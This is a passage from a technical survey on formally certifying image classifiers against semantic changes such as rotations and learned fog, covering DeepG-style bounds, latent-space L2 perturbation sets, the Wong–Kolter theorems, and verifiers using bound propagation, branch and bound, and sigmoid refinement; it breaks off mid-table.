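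Another experiment tested whether it helps to bound the transformation as a whole. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, interval bounds certified no images, linear bounds on each separate operation certified 14%, and DeepG certified 90%. On a network with 312,000 neurons and 83.8% accuracy, DeepG certified 91.1% of images for rotations of up to 2°. Most of the time went to verifying the network, which took almost nine minutes per image, while computing the pixel bounds took about 25 seconds.

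These results also depend on training. For the two-pixel shifts, DeepG certified 12% of images on an ordinary MNIST network and 46.5% on one trained on randomly shifted digits. Adding training against small pixel changes raised the figure to 77%. Balunović and colleagues explain that the slack in the bounds acts like noise on the pixels, so networks that tolerate such noise are easier to certify. Pixel-ball robustness therefore helps with certifying shifts, even though the pixel ball is not the threat model.

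### Improvements since 2019

Later work made the bounds faster to compute or tighter. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) went back to intervals, which are looser than DeepG's lines but so fast to compute that a verifier can use far more pieces. The positions and weights in a rotation do not depend on the image, so their verifier, FGV, computes them once and applies them to a whole batch of images on a GPU. This made FGV fast enough to use during training, so they could train networks to have tight interval bounds. For rotations of up to 30°, they certified 94.2% of the 10,000 MNIST test images, taking under a thousandth of a second per image. DeepG had certified 86 of 100 images on its own network, taking 19 seconds per image.

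Yang and colleagues also trained a network that predicts a steering angle from a photograph of the road. For rotations of up to 2°, the certified range of its output was 5.4° wide on average. For a conventionally trained network, the range was 180° wide, which provides no guarantee.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) bounds each pixel with two line segments on each side instead of one. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, this raised the share of images certified for a 10° rotation from 20% to 48% when the rotation range was not split. The gain nearly disappeared when the range was split. On DeepG's benchmark of CIFAR-10 images with rotation and shear, a stronger network verifier raised the certified share from 54.2% to 65%, and the extra segments added one percentage point.

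The newest version, Super-DeepG, keeps DeepG's three steps but replaces the slow calculations. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, prove that the best line must touch at least one sampled point, so Super-DeepG can try each point with a simple formula instead of solving a linear program. It also replaces the repeated subdivision with an even grid. A GPU can then process all pixels at once. On MNIST, with 30° rotations split into 1° pieces, both systems certified the 98 images out of 100 that the network classified correctly. Super-DeepG took 0.4 seconds per image and DeepG took 211, though DeepG ran on a CPU rather than a GPU. With 6° pieces, both certified only 86 images.

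Super-DeepG depends less than FGV on special training. On a CIFAR-10 network that had not been trained for FGV, Super-DeepG certified 65% of images for rotations of up to 10°. FGV stopped improving at 23%, even when it split the rotation range into pieces of two millionths of a degree.

*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) extends DeepG's procedure from flat images to sets of points in three dimensions, with formulas for twisting and tapering as well as rotation and shearing. All these certificates are deterministic, unlike those from randomized smoothing over known transformations.

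### What a formula secures and where formulas run out

When a formula defines the perturbation set, the set contains exactly the images its author intended. Each image is the result of applying the stated operation to x, and the radius is in units such as degrees. The verifier's bounds also include other images, which can make a proof fail but do not change what a successful certificate covers. A learned generator, by contrast, may miss some of the intended changes and add unintended ones.

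But the set is exact only for the digital operation. Rotating an image leaves corners with no source pixels. DeepG fills them with black and Semantify-NN extends the pixels at the edge, whereas a tilted camera would record more of the street. The range must also be chosen carefully, since a "turn right" arrow rotated by 90° can become "straight ahead".

Splitting takes exponentially more computation as the number of parameters grows. If one parameter needs 60 pieces, two need 3,600 and eight need about 1.7 × 10^14. Yang and colleagues found that DeepG took 19 seconds per MNIST image for rotation and 368 seconds for shifts in two directions.

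The main limitation is that most semantic changes have no usable formula. The haze above is uniform, while real fog thickens with distance, which a single photograph does not record. Turning a head reveals parts of the face that were hidden in the original image. Nobody can write a formula for how a particular face will age, or how snow will settle on a particular sign. Mangal and colleagues claim that semantic similarity as a whole cannot be formalised, but some individual changes, such as rotation and changes in hue, can be.

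Semantify-NN needs only linear bounds on each activation function, so a trained generator can replace the formula in front of the classifier. But tight bounds are harder to obtain through a large network than through a short formula. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) reports that passing bounds through image-to-image transformations often leaves them too loose to be useful.

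## Why learned perturbations are modelled as small L2 changes in latent space

There is no exact formula for fog or snow, but a trained generator can take its place. Unlike a rotation angle, the generator's input is a latent code, a list of numbers with no names or units, so researchers have to decide which codes represent harmless changes. Most allow every code within some L2 distance of a centre. They adopted this choice from work on adversarial attacks, and most of the reasons for it concern convenience.

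### From attacks to perturbation sets

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, wanted misclassified images that a classifier might really encounter, without artificial noise. They trained a GAN and a second network, the inverter I, which maps an image to a code. For an image x, they looked for the code nearest to I(x) whose generated image gets a different label:

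z* = the z that minimises ‖z − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x).

Their basic search draws 5,000 random codes close to I(x), generates an image from each and classifies it. If no label changes, the search widens the range by 0.01 and tries again. It needs only the classifier's labels, so it also works on classifiers that are not neural networks. Random sampling can miss closer codes, so the distance it finds is an upper bound on the smallest distance that changes the label.

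Zhao and colleagues assume that a small move in latent space preserves the true class, and they concede that a large one may not. On MNIST, with codes of 64 numbers, the average distance their attack found was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.5% test accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet, a small neural network with 98.7%. In a pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses per question, respondents said the image looked handwritten in 88% of answers for the random forest's images and 71% for LeNet's. Zhao and colleagues did not have to set a limit on "small", because they could report the shortest distance the attack found, but a certificate needs a radius fixed in advance.

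Other attacks dropped the distance limit. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), Song and colleagues placed no restriction on the attacker, according to Wong and Kolter. *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space* (2023) also sets no explicit limit on the change and relies on a GAN to keep the images realistic. Such attacks can expose failures, but they do not define a set of inputs over which a verifier could usefully certify a classifier. A generator trained on all ten digits produces every digit somewhere in its latent space, so no useful classifier gives the same answer across that whole space.

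Robey, Hassani and Pappas used generators for training in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020). Wong and Kolter, working at the same time, describe that model as a GAN that translates images from one dataset's style to another's and learns simple changes without needing pairs of pictures of the same scene. They trained their own model on such pairs and defined the latent ball that later certificates use. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues used the same ball for formal verification in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022). Robey also worked on that project, and his dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), includes both the training method and the verifier.

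### The learned set and its radius

In the learned set S(x), Wong and Kolter allow the codes z = u·σ(x) + μ(x) with ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε, where μ(x) and σ(x) are the mean and spread of the prior for the image x. Multiplying coordinate by coordinate, if μ(x) = (1, −2) and σ(x) = (0.5, 2), then u = (1, 1) gives z = (1.5, 0). The ball in u is therefore an ellipsoid in z, longer in the coordinates where the prior is wide. The same ε thus allows different changes for different images and different generators, as Wu and colleagues point out, which means that certified radii from two generators are not comparable.

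Wong and Kolter choose ε from data. They encode each validation pair (x, x̃), where x̃ is the changed image, and measure how far the encoder's mean μ(x, x̃) lies from the prior's mean:

ε = the largest value of ‖(μ(x, x̃) − μ(x)) / σ(x)‖₂ over all the pairs.

Wong and Kolter applied this rule to three kinds of change. The radius was 14 for MNIST digits rotated by up to 45°, resized by up to 30% and placed at random on a larger canvas. It was 28 for CIFAR-10 images with one of twelve corruptions, such as fog, blur or JPEG compression, and 17 for photographs of rooms and other scenes under 25 lightings. A single extreme pair determines each radius. They accept this because they think a set that is too small is usually worse for studying attacks than one that is too large.

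### The argument from the Gaussian prior

The density of a standard Gaussian in k dimensions satisfies

log p(u) = −‖u‖₂²/2 − (k/2) log 2π.

Under a standard Gaussian prior, the density of a latent code u depends only on its L2 norm, and an L2 ball around zero contains exactly the codes whose density exceeds some threshold. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) uses this fact to define a threat model in which the attacker may choose the most damaging noise among all noise of at least a given likelihood. When the noise is Gaussian, this is equivalent to limiting its L2 norm.

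This is the only one of the usual reasons for L2 that concerns which images belong in the set, and it depends on the prior. A prior whose density falls off with the sum of the absolute coordinates would favour an L1 ball. A uniform prior on a cube has the same density everywhere inside the cube, so it favours no ball. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) notes that both Gaussian and uniform priors are used for GANs. The designer picks the prior before training, usually because it is easy to sample from.

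A likely latent code does not necessarily produce a likely image, even with a Gaussian prior, as Buzhinsky and colleagues acknowledge. The generator can map a large region of codes to a few similar images and a small region to many different ones, so equal distances in latent space may not produce equal changes in the image.

The prior also doesn't determine which images have nearby codes. Suppose we rotate every code about the origin by an angle that grows with its norm. The codes still follow the same Gaussian, and a generator that first undoes the rotation produces the same distribution of images. But a small ball around a given code now produces a different set of images. If nearby codes give similar images, that is because of how the networks were built and trained, and we have to check it by looking at the images.

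### Reasons of convenience

An L2 ball is convex, and a program can easily move a code u outside it to the nearest point inside by multiplying u by ε/‖u‖₂. With ε = 2.5, the code (3, 4) has norm 5 and moves to (1.5, 2). Projected gradient descent, the standard attack, does this after every step. A box is also convex, and projecting onto it is just as easy, since each coordinate outside its limits moves to the nearest limit. Convexity and easy projection are therefore reasons to use a simple shape, but not reasons to choose L2 in particular.

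Existing tools also accept L2 balls. Wong and Kolter could apply adversarial training and randomized smoothing to latent codes with little modification. L2 is the natural choice for smoothing because the method adds Gaussian noise. Verifiers give less reason to prefer L2. Those that propagate linear bounds can handle either a ball or a box, but the framework of Wu and colleagues accepts only linear conditions on the input, which can describe a box exactly but not a ball, since a ball needs a quadratic condition.

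Finally, a ball has a single radius, so researchers can report one number and plot certified accuracy against it. Wong and Kolter found that the radius determines which kinds of change are covered, as well as how strong they can be. In their CIFAR-10 model, each corruption occupies its own range of distances from the centre. Among images at the dataset's highest severity, a ball of radius 5 contains the codes of all those with defocus blur, motion blur or JPEG compression, but leaves out those with frost, fog, snow, glass blur or elastic distortion. If the road-sign generator behaved in the same way, a certificate at a modest radius might cover severe blur but no dense fog.

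### How much of the prior a ball contains

In many dimensions, random Gaussian codes almost never land near the centre, even though density is highest there, because the region near the centre has so little volume. The squared norm of a standard Gaussian code is a sum of k squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so a typical norm is about √k. In two dimensions, 95% of codes lie within 2.45 of the centre. The table covers longer codes.

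| Numbers in the code | Typical norm | Radius containing 95% of codes | Share of codes within 2.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.45 | 95% |
| 8 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 35% |
| 64 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 4 × 10^−22 |
| 128 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 10^−60 |
| 256 | 16.0 | 17.2 | 10^−156 |

When a latent code has 128 numbers, a ball of radius 10 around the mean contains only about 3% of random codes, and one of radius 12.5 contains 95%. Nearly all codes therefore lie in a thin shell about 11.3 from the mean. A much smaller ball around the mean contains almost none of the changes the model would produce at random.

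The radii that Wong and Kolter use are too large to count as small latent changes, because they cover nearly everything the generator would normally produce. Their MNIST model has 128-dimensional codes, and its radius of 14 covers about 99.99% of the prior. Their lighting model has 256-dimensional codes, and its radius of 17 covers about 92%.

Many real changes lie much closer to the centre than the prior's shell. Half of the lighting changes in the dataset have encoder means within 7.35 of the centre, a ball that contains about 10^−44 of the prior. For the CIFAR-10 corruptions, half are within 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2, although the full radius is 28. A likely explanation is that many coordinates carry little information about the change. For such a coordinate, the encoder returns roughly the prior, so its mean adds almost nothing to the distance, whereas in a randomly drawn code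 the same coordinate adds about 1 to the squared norm.

So a ball can contain almost none of the prior's probability mass and still contain the codes of many real changes. That mass is a poor guide to the ball's usefulness, and the distances of encoded examples from its centre are a better one. This also weakens the Gaussian argument, which justifies the ball by how likely codes are under the prior.

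### Two conditions on a learned set

Wong and Kolter propose two tests of whether a learned set represents the real changes. One is the necessary subset property. A set S(x) has this property for an image x and its changed version x̃, with error at most δ, if it contains an image within distance δ of x̃. A classifier that is robust over S(x) is therefore robust to at least one image close to the real changed image.

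The sufficient likelihood property requires the set to assign x̃ a probability density of at least δ when codes are drawn from the prior restricted to the ball. This matters for training on random samples, because a set could contain a good copy of x̃ at a code that random sampling never finds. A worst-case certificate needs only the first property.

Neither condition limits what else the set contains. The set of all possible images satisfies the first condition with zero error, yet it is useless as a threat model. The conditions therefore guard against omitting real changes, but not against including images that don't belong, which Tramèr and colleagues found in pixel balls.

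### What Theorem 1 promises

The first theorem links the necessary subset property to the quantities that training minimises. Take a pair (x, x̃). Let D be an upper bound on the average squared reconstruction error, summed over the pixel values, when codes come from the encoder's Gaussian for this pair. (Wong and Kolter write it as −2R − m log 2π, where R is a lower bound on the average log-likelihood.) Let K_i/2 be an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence in coordinate i. This divergence is the training penalty on the difference between the encoder's Gaussian and the prior. Choose any α between 0 and 1, and let r be the radius that contains a share 1 − α of a standard Gaussian. Then some code z satisfies both

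‖(z − μ(x)) / σ(x)‖₂ ≤ Br + √(ΣK_i) and ‖G(z, x) − x̃‖₂² ≤ D/(1 − α).

The constant B limits how much wider the encoder's Gaussian can be than the prior in any coordinate. It depends on the K_i and equals 1 when every K_i is zero.

The proof first shows that some code near the encoder's mean has an error of at most D/(1 − α). A share 1 − α of the encoder's codes lies within r of its mean, measured in the encoder's own units. If all of those codes had a larger error, they alone would push the average error above D. The proof then bounds this code's distance from the prior's mean. Changing units multiplies the distance from the encoder's mean by at most B, and the gap between the two means adds at most √(ΣK_i), so the triangle inequality gives a bound of Br + √(ΣK_i).

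The theorem thus guarantees that a generated image close to x̃ exists within a stated radius, which can be estimated from the averages reported for MNIST. The divergence is 22.2, so ΣK_i is 44.4 and its square root is 6.7. If the divergence is spread evenly over 128 coordinates, B is about 1.44, and any other spread makes it larger. With α = 0.05, r is 12.5, so the radius is at least 1.44 × 12.5 + 6.7, or about 25. Wong and Kolter use a set with a radius of 14, for which the theorem gives no guarantee at any useful value of α, so the evidence for that set has to come from measurement.

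The theorem also assumes that the bounds D and K_i hold for the pair in question. A low average loss does not guarantee this, because a few unusual pairs can still have a high loss. Wu and colleagues nevertheless summarise the theorem as covering any pair from a real distribution shift once the average loss is low enough. Applying it to a new kind of fog requires measuring the loss on examples of that fog.

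Wong and Kolter note that as training approaches its theoretical limits, the radius shrinks to r and the error to zero, though they add that real autoencoders may not reach those limits. Both limits can hold together only in the trivial case where x has a single changed version. If every K_i is zero, the encoder's Gaussian is the same for all changed versions of x, so the code carries no information about which version was encoded, and the error can't be zero if there is more than one. A useful code must carry that information, which requires nonzero divergence.

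A second theorem addresses sufficient likelihood by bounding the average squared error over random codes from the ball. The bound is D/(1 − α) times a factor H, which grows exponentially with r and the K_i. H is a product over all 128 coordinates, and with the MNIST values above, a single coordinate contributes a factor of more than 10^100. The theorem shows that the error is finite and tied to the training loss, but the bound is too large here to be useful in practice.

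A low training loss also doesn't limit how bad the worst image in the set can be. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error function that is zero except for a spike of height a and width 2/a² at the centre. As a grows, the average error goes to zero while the maximum goes to infinity. Similarly, a generator can be accurate on average and still produce bizarre images from a few codes in the ball, and a verifier has to cover those codes too.

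### The measured errors

Wong and Kolter estimated these errors on test images. For each pair, they first compared x̃ with the image generated from the encoder's mean code. They then ran gradient descent from that code to search the ball for a closer image. They also compared x̃ with images from random codes in the ball, and searched for the code in the ball whose image was furthest from x̃.

| Change | Encoder's code | Closest image found | Random image | Furthest image found |
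|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation, resizing and shift | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10, twelve corruptions | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
| Lighting, lowest resolution | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.13 |

The paper's summary gives approximation errors of 0.11, 0.005 and 0.006. The CIFAR-10 figure comes from the encoder, because the search ended at a slightly worse image than the one it started from. The search took 50 steps of fixed length, which can overshoot a minimum.

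All the figures are squared errors averaged over the pixel values, but Wong and Kolter do not give the pixel scale. If it runs from 0 to 1, an error of 0.005 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.07 per value, or 18 brightness levels out of 255. The MNIST figures cannot all compare images on that scale, because the average squared difference between two such images is at most 1, and the furthest images average 1.03. Either the program rescaled the pixels or the generator produced values outside the normal range. We therefore cannot safely conclude that the CIFAR-10 model is 20 times as accurate as the MNIST one.

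Comparing figures within a row avoids this problem. The best available image has about a fifth of the squared error of a random one for MNIST, a sixth for CIFAR-10 and an eighth for lighting, so the models have learned something about the particular changes. The MNIST row also shows a weakness in the rule for choosing the radius. The rule guarantees that the ball contains the encoder's mean codes for the validation pairs, but on MNIST those codes give images with nearly three times the error of the best available ones.

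Wong and Kolter also tried to learn an ordinary L-infinity ball in pixel space, using MNIST digits with noise of up to 0.3. The closest images their search found had errors of 0.25 to 0.27, against 0.32 for random ones, so searching helped very little. The result suggests that latent models suit changes in which a few numbers determine what happens to every pixel, which is not the case for noise that is independent at each pixel.

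A model can learn structured changes from few examples per image. An MNIST model trained on only one changed version of each digit reached an error of 0.10, as good as a model trained on a new version each time. However, the training set contained 59,000 digits, and all of them underwent the same simple family of changes.

### Other shapes and other centres

Zhao and colleagues and Buzhinsky and colleagues centre the search at or near the image's own code, because their generators do not take x as an input. This avoids the region around the Gaussian's centre, where almost no samples fall. In 128 dimensions, a random move of length 3 from a code of norm 11.3 gives a norm of about 11.7, which is still within the shell where most samples lie. But the code has to describe the whole picture as well as the change, so a move can alter the digit or the building itself. The centre of the ball also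 decodes to a reconstruction, G(I(x)), which can differ from the real image even with no perturbation.

Buzhinsky and colleagues reduce the first problem by training a separate generator for each class. If a generator has only ever seen bedrooms, a move in its latent space should lead to another bedroom. They also correct for the way that noise lengthens codes. Starting from a code l, they compute

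l′ = (l + sδ)/√(1 + s²),

where δ is standard Gaussian noise and s its strength. The denominator keeps the distribution of codes unchanged. Their face generator uses codes of 511 numbers, with a typical norm of 22.6. At s = 1, adding the noise without the denominator would raise this to 32, where the generator had practically no training. The attack then replaces the random noise with the worst noise of limited norm. As a result, its ball has its centre at l/√(1 + s²), a shortened version of the image's code. In their experiments, shortening a code moved the picture towards an average member of its class.

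A box limits each coordinate separately. It suits generators that have named inputs with known ranges, such as the road-scene generator that takes the distance to the car ahead. It is a poor match for unnamed Gaussian coordinates in high dimensions. To contain 95% of random codes of 128 numbers, a box has to extend about 3.5 in each direction, so its corners have a norm of 40. A ball that contains the same share has a radius of 12.5. A verifier that uses the box must also cover corner codes that the generator was never trained on, and may fail because of the images they produce.

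The smallest variant fixes a direction v and allows only the codes z₀ + tv, with t between 0 and some limit. If v thickens the fog, t acts like the angle in a rotation layer, and a verifier can split the range of t into short pieces. The certificate covers only one sequence of images, in which lighting and blur stay fixed. Someone also has to find v and confirm that it changes only the fog.

The conditional generator differs from all of these in that it learns what counts as a change from pairs of images. Gowal and colleagues trained a GAN without any information about the changes and relied on it to separate them from the content, but Wong and Kolter object that it is not obvious what the resulting set will capture. With paired data, the people who collect it put together two photographs of the same sign and so treat any difference between the two as harmless. These pairs determine what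 kinds of change the set represents, and the L2 norm only limits how far the generator may go beyond them.

How the pairs are formed also affects the code norm and the divergence. On CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter compared a model that always receives the clean image as x with one that receives a randomly chosen corrupted version. The first model had a median code norm of 3.9 and a divergence of 69, compared with 10.8 and 183 for the second. They recommend using the clean image whenever there is one. The lighting dataset has no neutral version of a scene, so they trained on random pairs of its 25 lightings. The centre of the ball then depends on the lighting in the photograph the user supplies.

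## Verifying a whole latent region through generator and classifier

After choosing a generator and a radius, one has to prove that the classifier gives the same answer for every code in the latent ball. A deterministic verifier does this by computing bounds on the composed network. The photograph x is fixed during the proof, so the verifier can compute μ(x) and σ(x) once and fold x into the constants of the generator's first layer, leaving the code as the only variable input.

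### Interval bounds and linear bounds

Consider a code that is a single number z between −1 and 1, and a generator that produces images of two pixels, G(z) = (1 + z, 1 − z). Let f(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 1 stand for the classifier's margin, so that a positive value means the label is unchanged. (The pixel values go up to 2 to keep the arithmetic simple.)

Interval bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, one layer at a time. Each pixel lies between 0 and 2, so the computed bounds on the margin are 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. Because the lower bound is negative, it doesn't certify the region. The margin could equal −1 only if both pixels were 0, which requires z = −1 for the first and z = 1 for the second. No single code does both, but the method can't rule this out because it bounds each pixel separately.

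Linear bounds keep this link by expressing each neuron's limits as functions of z. In the example, the pixels are already linear in z, and substituting them into the margin gives (1 + z) + (1 − z) − 1 = 1. The z terms cancel, so the margin is 1 for every code.

Verifying the two networks separately is therefore a mistake. Enclosing the generator's images in a pixel box first would mean certifying the classifier on the whole square from (0, 0) to (2, 2), even though the generator produces only the diagonal from (0, 2) to (2, 0).

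Real networks contain ReLUs, which are not linear. If a ReLU's input y is always positive or always negative, the verifier can replace it exactly by y or by 0. If y ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two lines:

a·y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), for any slope a between 0 and 1.

This is called a linear relaxation. DeepPoly and CROWN, two closely related methods, start from the margin and substitute these lines backwards through the layers until the expression depends only on the code. A simple formula then gives the minimum of the resulting linear function over a box or a ball.

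### Branch and bound

Whether a proof succeeds can depend on the slope a. Let z again range from −1 to 1, and take G(z) = (ReLU(z), z) and f(x) = x₁ − x₂/2 + 1/4. The true margin is |z|/2 + 1/4, which is never below 1/4. With a = 0, the lower bound is −z/2 + 1/4, which falls to −1/4 at z = 1. With a = 1, it is z/2 + 1/4, which falls to −1/4 at z = −1. DeepPoly uses one of these two slopes, so it cannot prove that the margin is positive. A slope of 1/2 gives the exact minimum, 1/4. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, as its developers explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

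In larger networks, even the best slopes usually leave some slack. Branch and bound removes this slack by dividing the problem. In the example, the verifier can split at z = 0. For negative z, the ReLU returns 0 and the margin is −z/2 + 1/4. For positive z, the ReLU returns z and the margin is z/2 + 1/4. Both margins are at least 1/4, so the proof succeeds with any choice of slope.

In general, the verifier computes a bound for each piece and discards the piece if the bound is positive. If it finds a code with a negative margin, it stops and returns that code as a counterexample. If neither happens, it splits the piece again. It can split the range of the code, which works well when the code has few numbers, or it can split on the sign of a ReLU's input. Once the sign of every ReLU's input is known, the network is linear and the bounds are exact, so the procedure is complete for ReLU networks.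 The number of pieces can still grow exponentially, as the hardness results imply.

### Why a generator makes the bounds looser

The generator adds layers before the classifier, so any slack in its bounds widens the computed range of every later neuron. A wider range is more likely to include zero, so more of the classifier's ReLUs need a relaxation or a split.

Generators also expand their input, whereas classifiers mostly shrink it. In one of the MNIST models of Wu and colleagues, the generator maps a code of 8 numbers through 200 hidden neurons to 784 pixels, so the images it can produce from a given digit form a set of at most eight dimensions. But the verifier must allow each relaxed neuron to take any value between its lower and upper lines, independently of the other neurons, so it has to certify the classifier on many images that no code produces.

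The output layer is also a problem because image generators often end in a sigmoid, σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)), or the similar tanh function, to keep pixel values within fixed limits. Splitting a ReLU once gives two exactly linear pieces, but sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped curves, so no finite number of splits makes every piece linear.

If a sigmoid's input ranges from −2 to 2, its output ranges from 0.12 to 0.88. DeepPoly encloses the curve between two parallel lines with a slope of about 0.105, which is the curve's slope at both ends. The lower line passes through the curve's left endpoint and the upper line through its right endpoint. At input 0, where the true output is 0.5, the lines allow any value from 0.33 to 0.67. An MNIST generator has 784 such outputs and a CIFAR-10 generator has 3,072, one for each pixel value.

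According to Wu and colleagues, earlier work on verification with generators avoided this problem by using only piecewise-linear networks. Existing verifiers could handle sigmoids, but only with one fixed set of bounds per problem. If those bounds were too loose, the verifier could not tighten them.

### Refining the sigmoid where a false counterexample appears

Wu and colleagues tighten the bounds step by step using a general technique called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. An abstraction is a simplified version of the network that allows everything the real network can do, and possibly more.

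The method first encloses each sigmoid between two lines, as above, then passes this abstraction to Marabou, a verifier that handles the ReLUs exactly by branch and bound. Marabou searches for a code in the allowed region and a value for every neuron that together satisfy all the bounds and give the wrong label. If none exist, the real network has no counterexample either, and the proof is complete.

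If Marabou finds a counterexample, the method checks it against the true sigmoids. Suppose the counterexample gives one pixel an input of 0 and an output of 0.35. The sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, so the counterexample is spurious, meaning it exists only in the abstraction. If every pixel had the correct output, the counterexample would be real and the classifier would not be robust.

To rule out a spurious counterexample, the method adds a bound that bends at the offending point. In the example, the output of 0.35 is too low, so the new lower bound has two segments that meet at (0, 0.5). The left segment is the tangent at 0, with a slope of 0.25, because the sigmoid curves upwards there. The right segment is a straight line to the curve's end at (2, 0.88), with a slope of 0.19, because the sigmoid curves downwards there. Both segments lie on or below the curve, so the bound is valid, and it excludes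 0.35. Wu and colleagues prove that two segments are always enough to exclude a spurious point and give rules for the slopes in every case.

Marabou then runs again on the tighter abstraction, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds a proof or a real counterexample, or runs out of time. Each cycle removes at least the last spurious counterexample, but this alone does not guarantee that the process ends.

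Every bend gives Marabou another place where it may have to branch, so the method adds at most 30 new bounds in the first cycle and doubles the limit in each later cycle. Wu and colleagues also tried giving every sigmoid bounds with two or three segments from the start. On five of six pairs of MNIST networks, these bounds certified smaller regions than the original two lines did without any refinement. The finer bounds were more accurate, but the extra branching took up the time available.

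A real counterexample may occur because the classifier fails on a plausible image or because the generator produces a bad image from the latent code. Wu and colleagues propose that people inspect the image to determine which network failed.

### The certified radii

Wu and colleagues compared three configurations. The first used DeepPoly/CROWN bounds without search, the second used Marabou's branch and bound but kept the two lines around each sigmoid, and the third added refinement. They tested learned shears of MNIST digits and learned fog on CIFAR-10 images, using the first 100 test images that each classifier labelled correctly. For each image, they raised the radius in steps of 0.02 until the verifier could not decide within 20 minutes whether the classifier was robust.

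The table gives the average certified radius for four of the ten generator-classifier pairs. The times are averages at the largest radius proved for each configuration.

| Change and networks | Bounds only | With branch and bound | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST shear, smallest pair | 0.104 | 0.139 (8 s) | 0.157 (84 s) |
| MNIST shear, largest pair | 0.082 | 0.116 (76 s) | 0.122 (163 s) |
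| CIFAR-10 fog, smaller pair | 0.219 | 0.273 (34 s) | 0.287 (141 s) |
| CIFAR-10 fog, larger pair | 0.120 | 0.154 (8 s) | 0.172 (140 s) |

Most of the gain comes from branch and bound. Across all ten pairs, it increased the average radius by 25% to 41%. Refinement added a further 5% to 13%, or 0.006 to 0.018 in absolute terms, which is less than one step of the search. The average number of refinement cycles ranged from 0.6 to 1.5 on MNIST and from 1.6 to 4.5 on CIFAR-10, which means many proofs needed few or no cycles.

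Refinement helped more in classifiers that use sigmoids throughout. On a pixel-ball benchmark for the 9x100 network, it raised the number of certified images from 57 to 96. The refinement started from a tighter kind of bound than DeepPoly's.

The paper defines the latent region by ‖z‖ ≤ δ without naming the norm. The method cannot describe a ball exactly, so the region is presumably a box in which each of the eight latent coordinates may change by up to δ. A proof for this box also covers the L2 ball of radius δ, which lies inside it. But in eight dimensions the box has 63 times the volume of the ball, so the verifier has to check a much larger region than an L2 claim requires.

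All these regions are small. A random code from the prior falls inside a box of half-width 0.157 about six times in 100 million. We can infer little from that share alone about which changes the box covers. Wu and colleagues do not report how far the codes of sheared digits lie from the centre, so we cannot convert a half-width of 0.157 into a strength of shear.

In another experiment, they fixed the radius and counted how many of 100 images they could certify within the time limit. They used the largest MNIST pair and the larger CIFAR-10 pair.

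| Change | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

On MNIST, changes that move the strokes were harder to certify at the largest radius than changes that leave them in place. Changes defined by hand-written formulas show a similar pattern, with rotation needing far more splitting than brightness. The MNIST comparison is rough because each row has its own generator, and a radius of 0.2 does not mean the same amount of change in each.

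The low numbers are probably due to the classifiers as well as the verifier. For shear at radius 0.5, no image received a certificate, yet the average run took 136 seconds, far below the 20-minute limit, which suggests that most runs ended with a real counterexample. The classifiers in both tables were trained in the ordinary way, and training on the generator's images led to more certificates.

### Replacing the decoder with an invertible head

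*Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) removes the generator from the proof. Latent variable models (LVMs) include variational autoencoders and GANs. Hanspal and Lomuscio object that including the decoder adds computing time and can hide a classifier's faults. If the decoder cannot generate glasses, every image in the region lacks them, and the verifier may wrongly suggest that glasses do not affect the classifier.

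They cut the classifier into two parts. The early layers F turn an image into a list of features, and the remaining layers T turn the features into scores. They attach an encoding head h, which turns the same features into a latent code. The head must be invertible, so that each code corresponds to exactly one list of features. A single layer was enough for the head in their experiments. A decoder learns to turn codes back into images, but it is used only to train the model and to display counterexamples.

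The code of an image x is h(F(x)). For any image x′ whose code z lies in the chosen region Z, the features are therefore F(x′) = h⁻¹(z), and the scores are T(h⁻¹(z)). The verifier only has to prove that

T(h⁻¹(z)) gives the same label for all z in Z.

This skips both the decoder and the early layers of the classifier, which are usually the largest.

Using an encoding head instead of a generator also changes the perturbation set S(x). With a generator, S(x) consists of the images produced from the codes in Z. With an encoding head, it consists of all images whose codes fall in Z, including real photographs, so the quality of the decoder does not affect the certificate. But the classifier's early layers now help determine which images belong to the set. If fog disturbs these layers so much that the foggy sign's code lands outside Z, the certificate does not cover the foggy sign, even though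 this is the failure one would want to find. Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge the concern that the network helps define its own specification, and answer that the early layers and the head together act as an ordinary encoder. That is true, but a user still has to encode real foggy photographs and check that their codes lie in Z.

Most of the experiments use one-dimensional sets, which are straight segments between the codes of two photographs. The table shows results on 100 such problems for a classifier that predicts gender from 64 by 64 photographs of faces. The two photographs in each problem differ in head pose.

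| Path the verifier has to cover | Activations | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided | Average time per proof |
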